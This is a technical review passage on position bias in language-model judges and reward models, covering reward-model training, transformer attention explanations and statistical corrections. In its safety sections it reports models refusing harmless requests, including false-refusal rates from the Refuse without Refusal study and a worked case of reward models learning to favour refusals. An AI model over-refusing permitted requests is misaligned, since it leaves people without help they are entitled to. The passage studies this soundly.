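In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked a preference for one position through several stages of training a reward model for Chinese creative writing. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders, and it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on them.

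In this filtered data, the first and second texts each win exactly half the time. The fine-tuned model still favored the second text, whereas Claude favored the first. The win rates in the training data can't explain the fine-tuned model's bias, so balancing them doesn't ensure that a reward model is free of order effects.

Jia and colleagues next used reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders, rewarding correct verdicts. The share of verdicts for the first text drifted toward 50% but still varied from batch to batch. To steady this share, they gave a correct verdict more weight the less often the model had chosen that position in the batch. If 60% of verdicts favored the first text, correct verdicts for the first had a weight of 0.8 and those for the second 1.2. This visibly reduced the variation.

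A 50% share shows only that the model no longer favored one position overall. Jia and colleagues don't report position consistency. The finished model was only 57.5% and 54.8% accurate on their two writing tests, so many of its verdicts may have been close to guesses.

### From AI-written labels to a trained model

Position bias became a concern for training as soon as developers began replacing human preference labels with AI-generated ones. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) described it in such labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found it in Google's PaLM 2 models, especially the smaller ones, and averaged the labels from both orders. *HRLAIF* (2024) did the same for labels of helpfulness and harmlessness. A survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still lists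 position bias among the inherent weaknesses of AI feedback.

Without such a correction, what happens depends on how the pipeline orders the responses. Suppose that a labeler judges pairs in random order and a scalar reward model trains on the labels. The reward model never sees which slot a response occupied, so it can't learn to favor a slot. It learns only how often each response won. With the earlier formula for choices averaged over both orders, if one response is better by $d=1$ and the first slot adds $\beta=2$, the better response wins 61% of the time instead of 73%. The reward model then learns a gap of

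$$\ln\frac{0.61}{0.39} \approx 0.45$$

instead of 1. The better response still gets the higher reward, but by less than half the proper margin.

Randomizing the order therefore turns the labeler's preference for one position into noise, which weakens the preferences the reward model learns. This effect is unlikely to be even across subjects. If the labeler relies on position more for some subjects, the reward model will learn weaker preferences about them. In safety training, the reward model could then penalize one kind of harm clearly and another only faintly.

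A fixed order is more dangerous because the reward model can learn a labeler's preference for a slot as a preference for the kind of response placed there. Suppose a pipeline always places a refusal first and a helpful answer second, and the labeler favors the first slot by $\beta=1$. When the two responses are equally good, the labeler picks the refusal 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to score refusals 1 point higher.

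*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces the last step for a different bias, a systematic shift in human raters' preferences. Training usually maximizes the reward while penalizing departures from the original model, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. An unearned bonus of 1 point then multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, a model that refused 10% of some type of request would end up refusing 23%. If the pipeline had put refusals in the unfavored slot, the rate would drop to 4%. These numbers are invented, and as the paper notes, the real change also depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure.

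### Pairwise rewards during training

Some developers use a generative model instead of a scalar one to compare responses during training. Xu, Liu and colleagues compare each new response with a reference response from the same model. They run each comparison in both orders and average the two verdicts, so a response earns 0, ½ or 1. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a slot bonus of 0.3 would affect four responses.

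| Quality relative to the reference | Correct reward | New response always first | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| +0.2 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| +0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the new response always comes first, one that is slightly worse than the reference gets the same reward as the best one. Averaging the results from both orders turns responses slightly better and slightly worse than the reference into ties. The bonus for coming first doesn't favor any particular content in either case, so its main effect is to blur small differences.

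The responses compared during training often differ only slightly, because they all come from the same model. The hard version of SAGE has similarly close pairs, and even the most consistent judge changed its verdict on a quarter of them. A preference for one slot that hardly matters when a benchmark compares very different models could therefore matter much more during training.

Another option is to discard pairs whose verdicts flip, as Xu, Liu and colleagues do when training on preference pairs. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) describes a related filter that drops responses on which several judges disagree, and warns that it could remove cases where one judge correctly identifies a safety problem that the others miss. Discarding flipped pairs carries a similar risk if a judge detects a subtle danger in only one of the two orders.

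### Order that the trained model can see

When a judge compares two responses, the model in training has no information about which position its own response will occupy. It can learn to write longer or more flattering answers if those receive higher rewards, but it can't learn to make its response appear first in the comparison.

When a prompt lists options, the model in training sees them in the same order as the reward model does. If a scalar reward model gives extra credit for choosing the first option, the model in training can learn to choose it. Shuffling the options doesn't average out this bias, because the extra credit goes to whichever option is first in each prompt. Position effects in scalar reward models may therefore affect a trained model more directly than those in other reward models, even though they seem less serious.

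Fein and colleagues suggest that models may learn position biases from reward models in this way, but they didn't train a model to find out. They tested a simpler way of optimizing for reward, using a reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, but only for their correction of length bias.

### Effects on the safety of trained models

Lee and colleagues come closest to measuring an effect on safety. Human raters judged 88% of replies harmless for a model trained on AI-written labels, compared with 76% for one trained on human labels and 64% for the model before either kind of training. They averaged every AI-written label over both orders to correct for order effects. Training on corrected labels can therefore make a model less harmful, but the experiment had no model trained on uncorrected labels, so how much the correction contributed is unknown.

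None of these studies trains the same model with and without an order correction and compares the safety of the resulting models. *BiasReducer* (2026) did this kind of comparison for other biases. It trained two small models with an original reward model and with an edited version, and found that the edited rewards reduced verbosity and sycophancy while preserving response quality.

The same design would work for testing order effects. One labeler could judge the same pairs, each containing a refusal and an answer, with the refusal always first, always second, in random order, and in both orders with the results averaged. Researchers could then train a model on each set of labels and measure how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests. Comparing the models would show whether the labeler's preference for the first or second position changes what a model refuses, and whether random order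 is enough to prevent this.

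## Explanations from the architecture and training of language models

Judges differ in how strongly order affects them and in which position they favor, but almost all are transformers, the network design behind current language models. Some explanations of order effects start from this shared design, and others from the training text. The best evidence comes from experiments that change either the design or the training text and keep everything else the same.

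### How order enters the computation

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into the one being updated. The model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

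The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask allows each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models that generate text are trained to predict the next token, so they must not have access to it in advance. As a result, a model judging two answers processes the first without any information about the second, but has access to the first when it processes the second.

Position encodings make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. A decay mask lowers the score by a fixed amount for every token of distance between $i$ and $j$. The more common rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on each token's position, which also tends to weaken attention to distant text, though more gradually. Both should favor the second answer because it is closer to the verdict.

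### Why more layers favor early text

The causal mask has the opposite effect. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each one gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The table shows how much of the last token's content comes from each of the three.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

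The first token gains because it reaches the last one both directly and through the second, which already contains some of it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this doesn't depend on equal weights. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s content that comes from input token $j$ at depth $t$. For every token after the first,

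$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t,$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as the network gets deeper, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. In the limit, everything comes from the first token.

The proof assumes that the matrices behind the attention scores are bounded, so every visible token gets at least a little weight, and that the matrices that transform the content don't make it grow without limit. The network in the proof has one set of attention weights per layer and no position encoding. It also has no residual connections, which in real models add a token's previous representation back in after each layer.

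The first token in a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions, so both answers lose all their influence in the limit of infinite depth. At realistic depths, the formula suggests that the first answer keeps more influence than the second. But it gives only upper bounds on influence, and the second answer could have a smaller bound without having less influence.

Adding a decay mask creates a trade-off in which more layers move the peak of influence toward the start of the prompt and stronger decay moves it toward the end. With $t$ layers and decay strength $m$, influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. For 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens when $m=0.1$ and 19 when $m=1$. RoPE produces a similar trade-off. The theory is therefore compatible with a preference for either early or late text, depending on the model. But a single peak doesn't produce the best-known position effect in long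 prompts, in which text at both ends has high influence and text in the middle has low influence.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives that shape by including residual connections, which give the final token a direct path to the output while the causal mask still favors the start. Untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2 show the same pattern with and without RoPE, so position encodings aren't necessary for it. However, the advantage at the end applies only to the final token, which in a judge's prompt is the end of the template rather than the second answer.

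### The U-shaped accuracy curve

The pattern became widely known through *Lost in the Middle*, which Liu, Lin and colleagues published in early 2024. They gave models 2,655 questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the prompt. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points, sometimes below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

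Models without chat training showed the same curve, so chat training isn't needed to produce it. Encoder-decoder models, which can read the whole input without a causal mask, were less sensitive to position, but only on inputs no longer than those in their training. That fits the causal-mask explanation, but these models were also trained differently from the others.

Liu and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passages, so that the model could process each passage already knowing the question. This made the models almost perfect at looking up a code in a list, but barely changed how accuracy varied with a passage's position for ordinary questions. Not knowing the question in advance therefore can't be the main reason accuracy drops in the middle.

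Newer models still show the curve, but it is much flatter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 passages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3 1.7B. With 500 questions per language, chance could account for much of a 2-point gap. The test was also easier than Liu and colleagues' test, because the other passages were random rather than related to the question.

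Competing text can still cause large drops in accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school math problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. When solved problems surrounded it, three of four recent models did about equally well in both places, even at 64,000 tokens. When the surrounding problems were given without solutions, all four did 16 to 56 points worse in the middle than at the end. In the five older models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, so those models may have seen the right problem but answered another one.

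*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) increased Qwen3 models' attention to the middle passages, which raised accuracy there above accuracy at the beginning and end, inverting the U-shaped curve. Too little attention to the middle is therefore a plausible cause of the dip, although the extra attention could also compensate for some other cause.

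The curve is more relevant to harm detectors than to pairwise judges, because a comparison of two answers has no middle answer and both answers matter to the verdict. In harm detectors, dilution also weakens attention to a harmful passage.

### Making a judge treat two answers alike

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that changes how existing judge models process a pair of answers, without further training. One of its two changes to every layer lets the tokens of each answer attend to the other answer. Within an answer, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, which preserves the word order.

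Second, PINE replaces the answers' original positions. While the model processes one answer, PINE treats that answer as the last. When a later token attends to both answers, PINE treats the one with the higher attention score as nearer. It calculates these scores before applying the position encoding, so they don't depend on the original order. The researchers prove that the output is then identical in both orders.

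They tested PINE on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Both orders" is the average of the accuracy when the better response always comes first and the accuracy when it always comes second.

| Judge | Safety, both orders | Safety, PINE | Reasoning, random order | Reasoning, both orders | Reasoning, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
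| Llama 3 8B | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.7 | 67.7 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 53.0 | 61.4 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 50.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 61.0 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 77.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 84.6 | 85.0 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |

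Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the random order and report gains of 8 to 10 points on reasoning in most cases. But a random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for several judges it scored 5 to 9 points lower. That gap is too large to be chance, so the scores may not be comparable. PINE's mean gain on reasoning is 7.3 points over the random order but only 3.2 over the average of the two fixed orders, and on the second comparison Qwen 1.5 72B loses almost 7 points.

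Without PINE, swapping the responses changed 6% to 12% of the six larger judges' safety verdicts. PINE removed those flips but didn't consistently improve the judges' accuracy on safety, which changed by between −4.0 and +1.6 points. The researchers found that some judges altered with PINE gave too much weight to helpfulness on safety questions.

Order can reach a transformer's output only through the attention mask and the position encodings. PINE neutralizes both, which removes every order effect, including any that the model learned from its training data. It therefore shows how order affects a verdict, but not why a judge favors one position. PINE also acts in every layer, which makes it more thorough than removing a position direction from a reward model's final activations.

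A partial change shows more about the direction of the bias. Wang and colleagues kept RoPE but prevented the second answer from attending to the first. If the mask favors the first answer and RoPE favors the second, this should move judges toward the second. The next table gives the net preference for the first answer, which is accuracy when the better answer comes first minus accuracy when it comes second.

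| Judge and questions | Ordinary attention | Second answer can't see first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, safety | −0.7 | −6.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, safety | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | +14.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, reasoning | +7.8 | +16.6 |

Three of the four results moved as expected. On reasoning, though, the same change made Llama strongly favor the second answer and Qwen favor the first even more.

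### What training data can do

Researchers have also changed the training data. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the one item out of eight that matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favored early items more. When it was always first or last, networks with position encodings developed the U-shaped curve, while networks with a causal mask but no position encodings learned to favor the first item but not the last.

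In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which is a different paper from Liu and colleagues', Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those trained to recall only the last few words did better on the most recent ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had a U-shaped recall curve, meaning they recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. The larger Llama 3.2 1B still recalled nearly everything after the same training. T5, which can read the whole list without a causal mask, didn't favor the beginning.

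The researchers then disrupted attention sinks, the very strong attention that many parts of a model give to the first few tokens. This removed the preference for early items and made the models worse at recalling whole lists, but it didn't affect recall of the last few words. In these models, the preference for early items came from a mechanism that also helped them recall whole lists.

The most direct evidence that training data can determine which position a model favors comes from search. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing numerical representations of texts. They used queries whose answers were always at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of a document, or equally often in each. All eight models came to favor the position where answers appeared in their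 training data, even when they had previously favored a different one. Balanced data made them 56% to 87% less sensitive to position.

A retriever doesn't compare two answers in one prompt, so the retriever evidence shows what training can do but doesn't establish how it affected any particular judge. The reward model in *Writing-Zero* showed that balanced data may not be enough for a judge.

### Where training responses put the refusal

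The position of the refusal statement within training responses can also affect how often a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 responses to harmful requests and separated the refusal statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") from the explanation. They put the statement at the beginning, middle or end of the response, added 1,024 ordinary instructions with responses, and used each version to train models that had no earlier chat training.

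The table shows how often two of these models refused. The harmless requests, such as asking where to shoot a good photo, come from a test called XSTest and resemble harmful ones. The harmful requests come from AdvBench.

| Model | Refusal statement in training | Refuses harmless | Refuses harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Beginning | 61% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middle | 42% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | End | 40% | 98% |
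| Mistral 7B | Beginning | 51% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | Middle | 43% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | End | 40% | 97% |

Moving the statement away from the beginning reduced false refusals in both models. This is good evidence that the statement's position caused the change, because the researchers kept the requests and explanations nearly the same. The effect differs from the placement effects in the earlier experiments because nothing in the prompt moves when the model is in use.

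Kim and Kim conclude that an early refusal statement makes it harder for a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures for Llama support this, with $d'$ rising from about 1.8 to 2.3 between the first and last versions. For Mistral, $d'$ fell from about 2.3 to 2.1 while the threshold $c$ rose from −1.18 to −0.81, so the model became less likely to refuse either kind of request but no better at telling them apart. Refusal rates this close to 100% make $d'$ imprecise, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks.

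A model trained to open with a refusal may refuse harmless requests because it has to choose at the first word whether to refuse, but a further test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Kim and Kim removed the refusal statements and began every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" instead. Llama then refused 56% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 29% when the responses contained only the explanation. A fixed opening can therefore cause false refusals even if it isn't a refusal. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of fixed ones lowered the rate from 61% to 45%, which also suggests that repetition is part of the cause.

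### Why similar judges lean in opposite directions

None of these explanations predicts which position a particular judge will favor. On the safety pairs in RewardBench, Qwen 1.5 4B favored the second response. It was right 17% of the time when the better response came first and 83% when it came second. Qwen 1.5 110B, from the same family, favored the first response slightly, and was right 90% of the time when the better response came first and 80% when it came second.

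Larger models usually have more layers, so this contrast fits the prediction that depth favors early text. The models in between fit it less well, since the 7B model slightly favored the first response and the 32B model slightly favored the second. Larger models also differ in their training, and nobody has varied a judge's depth while keeping its training the same.

A fixed design can't be the full explanation, because the same judge can lean in different directions on different material, as GPT-4o did on general quality and safety. The prompt may contribute too. When Li and colleagues added five solved examples to multiple-choice questions, the gap between the best and worst positions for the correct answer grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2. For Qwen3 32B, it shrank from 7.8 to 3.4 points.

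Researchers could test whether a judge's position bias comes from its instruction data or from earlier training with a design from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of other biases. The design trains each of two models on the instruction data originally used for the other. If the two judges started with opposite position biases, the biases would switch if they came from the instruction data and stay the same if they came from earlier training.

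The theories also explain how much influence a text has, which is different from whether the judge prefers it. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models choosing from long lists kept picking early options although their attention patterns varied widely. A judge that gives extra weight to the first answer might weigh both its strengths and its faults more heavily. It would then favor the first of two good answers and the second of two bad ones, as the models in *Fragile Preferences* did with resumes. No experiment has yet tested this by changing a judge's attention to one answer and checking whether the effect reverses when both answers are bad.

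## Methods that correct for order

Nobody can yet predict from a judge's design which position it will favor. Most corrections therefore change the judge's prompt or how its verdicts are combined, rather than the judge itself. These don't require access to the model's internals, but removing a position direction from a reward model's activations does. The table lists the corrections roughly in order of effort.

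| Correction | Judge calls per pair | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to ignore order | 1 | Nothing |
| Randomize the order | 1 | Nothing |
| Have the judge reason before its verdict | 1, with a longer reply | Nothing |
| Judge both orders and call disagreement a tie | 2 | A rule for handling ties |
| Judge both orders and average | 2 | Ideally, the probability of each verdict |
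| Fit a statistical model with a position term | 1 or 2 | Many comparisons, with the order of each on record |

All of these methods apply to comparisons. A guardrail that reads one long document has no items to reorder, so splitting the document into chunks is more useful there.

### Instructions and random order

Telling a model to ignore order is easy, but it doesn't eliminate order effects. The template from Zheng and colleagues included such an instruction, and GPT-4 still changed its verdict on about a third of pairs when the responses were swapped. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) put a similar instruction in prompts that asked GPT-4o to rank lists of responses. GPT-4o still tended to favor earlier responses, though the correlation between position and judgment was weak (0.03 to 0.12). They didn't run the same prompts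 without the instruction, so it may have reduced a larger bias.

Randomizing the order stops a fixed order from helping one model throughout, but it leaves each verdict that depends on order to chance.

Balance also has to hold within each matchup, as *OSCAR* points out. Suppose model A comes first in every comparison with model B and second in every comparison with model C. Model A then appears equally often in each position, but both matchups are still biased.

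### Reasoning before the verdict

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether a judge depends less on order when it writes a brief explanation before choosing. They read the probability that the judge gave to each verdict, with and without the explanation, and measured the gap between the two orders on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (complete reversal). They also squared the gaps, which gives large ones more weight.

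| Judge and test | Average gap, no reasoning | Average gap, reasoning | Squared gap, no reasoning | Squared gap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.329 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.355 | 0.312 | 0.172 | 0.174 |

Reasoning left GPT-4o's average gap unchanged on RewardBench and reduced it on MT-Bench, but the average squared gap roughly doubled on both, so extreme position bias became more common. On RewardBench with reasoning, the average gap (0.086) and the average squared gap (0.083) were almost equal. Squaring shrinks any number between 0 and 1, so nearly every gap must have been close to 0 or 1, meaning either negligible or a complete reversal.

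The likely cause is that the judge writes an argument for one side and then almost always gives the matching verdict. If the argument depends on which response came first, as in the etiquette example, swapping the responses reverses the verdict. Without the argument, the judge might have given each response a probability near 50% in both orders.

Reasoning can still improve accuracy. On RewardBench's safety questions, with both orders averaged, it raised the accuracy of all three smaller judges, including Llama 3.1 8B (from 72.7% to 78.1%) and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging (from 55.5% to 74.2%). It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.8% to 88.5%. All four judges wrote only short explanations and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.

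The effect also depends on the format. When GPT-4o ranked lists of responses from MT-Bench, comparing them in pairs first reduced the correlation with position from 0.056 to 0.041, but it also reduced accuracy from about 86% to 84%.

### Judging both orders

The most common correction is to run the comparison once in each order, keep the verdict if both runs agree and otherwise record a tie. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compared this method with other corrections for five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. Used alone, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was not significant after adjusting for the number of tests. None of the other four judges improved significantly.

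Combining the swap with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning produced larger gains, raising agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.3 points, so the swap doesn't account for the whole improvement. Ties may also have contributed, because a tie counted as correct whenever the human label was a tie.

The second call can be inexpensive. With the combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 71.0% of comparisons at about $0.001 each, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 69.5% at about $0.015 each.

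In a test that used identical answers, none of the five judges had a net preference above 4 points, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. However, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found such tests to be a poor guide to safety comparisons.

Calling every disagreement a tie also discards information. Suppose a judge gives a response a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average of 67.5% still favors that response.

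Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two methods: combining a judge's two final verdicts, and averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict. They gave half a point for a tie, so a judge that always declared a tie would score 50%. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning scored 56.7% with the first method and 73.1% with the second. GPT-4o, which flipped its verdict much less often, scored 88.1% and 88.4%.

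The averaged probability is more useful than the verdict it implies. Converting each of Llama's averages into a definite verdict gave a mean squared error of 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Keeping the averages as probabilities reduced the error to 0.222. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, but graded verdicts or repeated runs can be used instead.

### What averaging does to a quality gap

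The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each candidate a quality score $q$ and predicts each comparison from the difference between two scores. With a position term, the log-odds that the first-shown response $i$ beats $j$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1-P(i \text{ beats } j)} = s\,(q_i-q_j)+b.$$

Here $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdicts. The slot preference $b$ is positive if the judge favors the first position and negative if it favors the second.

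Suppose $s=1$, one response is better by 0.4 and $b=2$. The log-odds that the better response wins are $0.4+2=2.4$ when it comes first and $0.4-2=-1.6$ when it comes second. It therefore wins 92% of the time in first position and 17% in second, for an average of 54%. In a model without $b$, a 54% win rate implies a quality gap of only 0.17. The average still favors the better response but understates the quality gap by more than half.

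The table repeats the calculation for other slot preferences. The last column shows how many verdicts a judge needs to measure a small quality gap as precisely as an unbiased judge would, if both orders are equally common.

| Slot preference $b$ | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average | Implied gap | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 1× |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 0.32 | 1.3× |
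| 2 | 92% | 17% | 54% | 0.17 | 2.4× |
| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 0.03 | 14× |

Converting each win rate to log-odds before combining them corrects the shrinkage. For $b=2$, the log-odds are 2.4 and −1.6. Half their sum is 0.4, the true gap, and half their difference is 2, the slot preference. Even an analyst who knows $b$ exactly still needs the extra verdicts, because a strongly biased judge's verdicts contain little information about quality.

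Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking if the slot preference varies by subject. Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.4 on self-harm questions, where $b=2$, and worse by 0.2 on an equal number of toxicity questions, where $b=0$. After averaging over both orders, A wins 54.2% of the self-harm comparisons and 45.0% of the toxicity comparisons. Its overall rate is 49.6%, so B appears slightly better. With no slot preference, A's overall rate would have been 52.4%.

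### Estimating the slot preference

An analyst can estimate $b$ without showing the judge every pair in both orders. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which sets of comparisons are sufficient. For example, suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. In the sum of the three log-odds, each quality score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and leave $3b$.

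A common benchmark design compares every model only with a fixed baseline, which always comes first. A strong baseline then produces the same results as a strong preference for the first slot. Reversing the order of some comparisons makes it possible to tell the two apart.

The calculation with three candidates assumes that the judge's own preferences contain no cycles. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles even within a single order, and the calculation could count them as a slot preference. Comparing the same pair in both orders avoids that problem.

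*OSCAR* tests the position term on 65,208 published judgments of general quality from four datasets. In one dataset, across 15 judges with usable estimates, the sensitivity measured after swap-and-average was a median of 93% of the estimate from a model that includes position. The ratio was 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout, both open models. Averaging is nearly adequate for a typical judge, but it badly understates the sensitivity of a few.

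Adding the position term reduced prediction error on new data by 14% to 23% across the four datasets, more than adding a term for length or for a judge's preference for its own model family. It also moved one open judge, Mixtral-8x7B, from 19th to 15th of 20 in sensitivity on the UltraFeedback dataset. On MT-Bench, it swapped the top two models, putting GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1, which matches the ranking from human votes. That match is modest evidence for the correction, since it rests on one swap in a ranking of only six models.

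A low sensitivity estimate can therefore result from position bias rather than an inability to recognize quality. A developer might still reasonably drop such a judge, because strong position bias makes many extra verdicts necessary.

The model's main weakness is that it gives each judge a single $b$ for a whole dataset. Earlier studies found that slot preferences can change direction with the task or the quality of the options. If $b$ were 2 on half of the questions and −2 on the other half, the estimate would be close to zero. The model would then show no position effect and would shrink the quality gaps as much as plain averaging does. A safety evaluation with enough comparisons should therefore estimate $b$ separately for each type of harm.

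### Order effects and agreement with people

A judge with no slot preference can still disagree with people. *DIAL* handles slot preference and disagreement with people in separate steps. It first estimates a slot preference and a set of quality scores for each judge. After removing the slot preferences, it finds the ranking that the judges share. Finally, it uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust that ranking and determine how much to rely on it.

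This can save a lot of human labor if the judges' shared ranking is sound. When $N$ models are ranked from $n$ human comparisons alone, the expected prediction error is about $(N-1)/(2n)$ above the minimum. If people's preferences follow the judges' shared ranking, the excess is about $1/(2n)$, which for 20 models is one nineteenth as large. But if people and judges disagree, a ranking tied to the judges has an error that more human comparisons can't remove. The adaptive version of *DIAL* therefore gives the human data more weight when the judges predict those data poorly.

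Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with every comparison shown in both orders. As a stress test, they took five order-sensitive judges, reversed the order in only 5% of comparisons, and added eight artificial judges that chose only by position. Methods that ignored order became worse at predicting held-out human votes, while *DIAL* remained stable.

On Chatbot Arena, ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone required at least 800 comparisons before the calculation worked reliably. *DIAL* produced rankings close to people's with fewer human comparisons. These were all judgments of general quality. To rank models by safety, people would have to record which response was safer, since the one they prefer isn't necessarily safer.

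*BayesJudge* also models human raters and AI judges together and updates its estimates as each comparison arrives. It allows ties and gives each human rater a table of probable errors. For judges comparing news summaries, it estimated position preferences of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where negative values favor the second position. The DeepSeek estimate was compatible with no preference.

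These values count twice in the log-odds, so they correspond to $b=-4.7$, $-1.1$ and $-0.2$ in the formula above. If two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't declare a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second one 99% of the time, GPT-4o mini 76% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 55%.

The paper suggests that combining judges with different biases makes their position effects cancel. But all three of these judges favor the second position, so a jury of them would too if the order were fixed. The protection against this bias comes from judging every pair in both orders.

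Removing order effects also does not settle whose judgment should count. In one test, *BayesJudge* predicted the withheld labels of a human rater. Using only human labels, it was right 43.7% of the time for experts and 68.9% for crowdworkers. Adding GPT-4o mini's verdicts, with a correction for order, raised accuracy to 65.3% for experts but lowered it to 42.3% for crowdworkers. Safety evaluators would face a similar choice if specialists and ordinary users disagreed about which response was safer.

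### Biases that order corrections can't remove

Statistical models can separate position from quality because a response can appear in either position. They can't do the same for a response's length, which stays fixed in every comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed feature $x$ to which the judge gives a bonus $c$. For any number $\delta$, the change

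$$q_i' = q_i+\delta x_i, \qquad c' = c-\delta$$

leaves every predicted verdict the same (with $s=1$). The data therefore can't show whether long responses win because they are better or because the judge favors length. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

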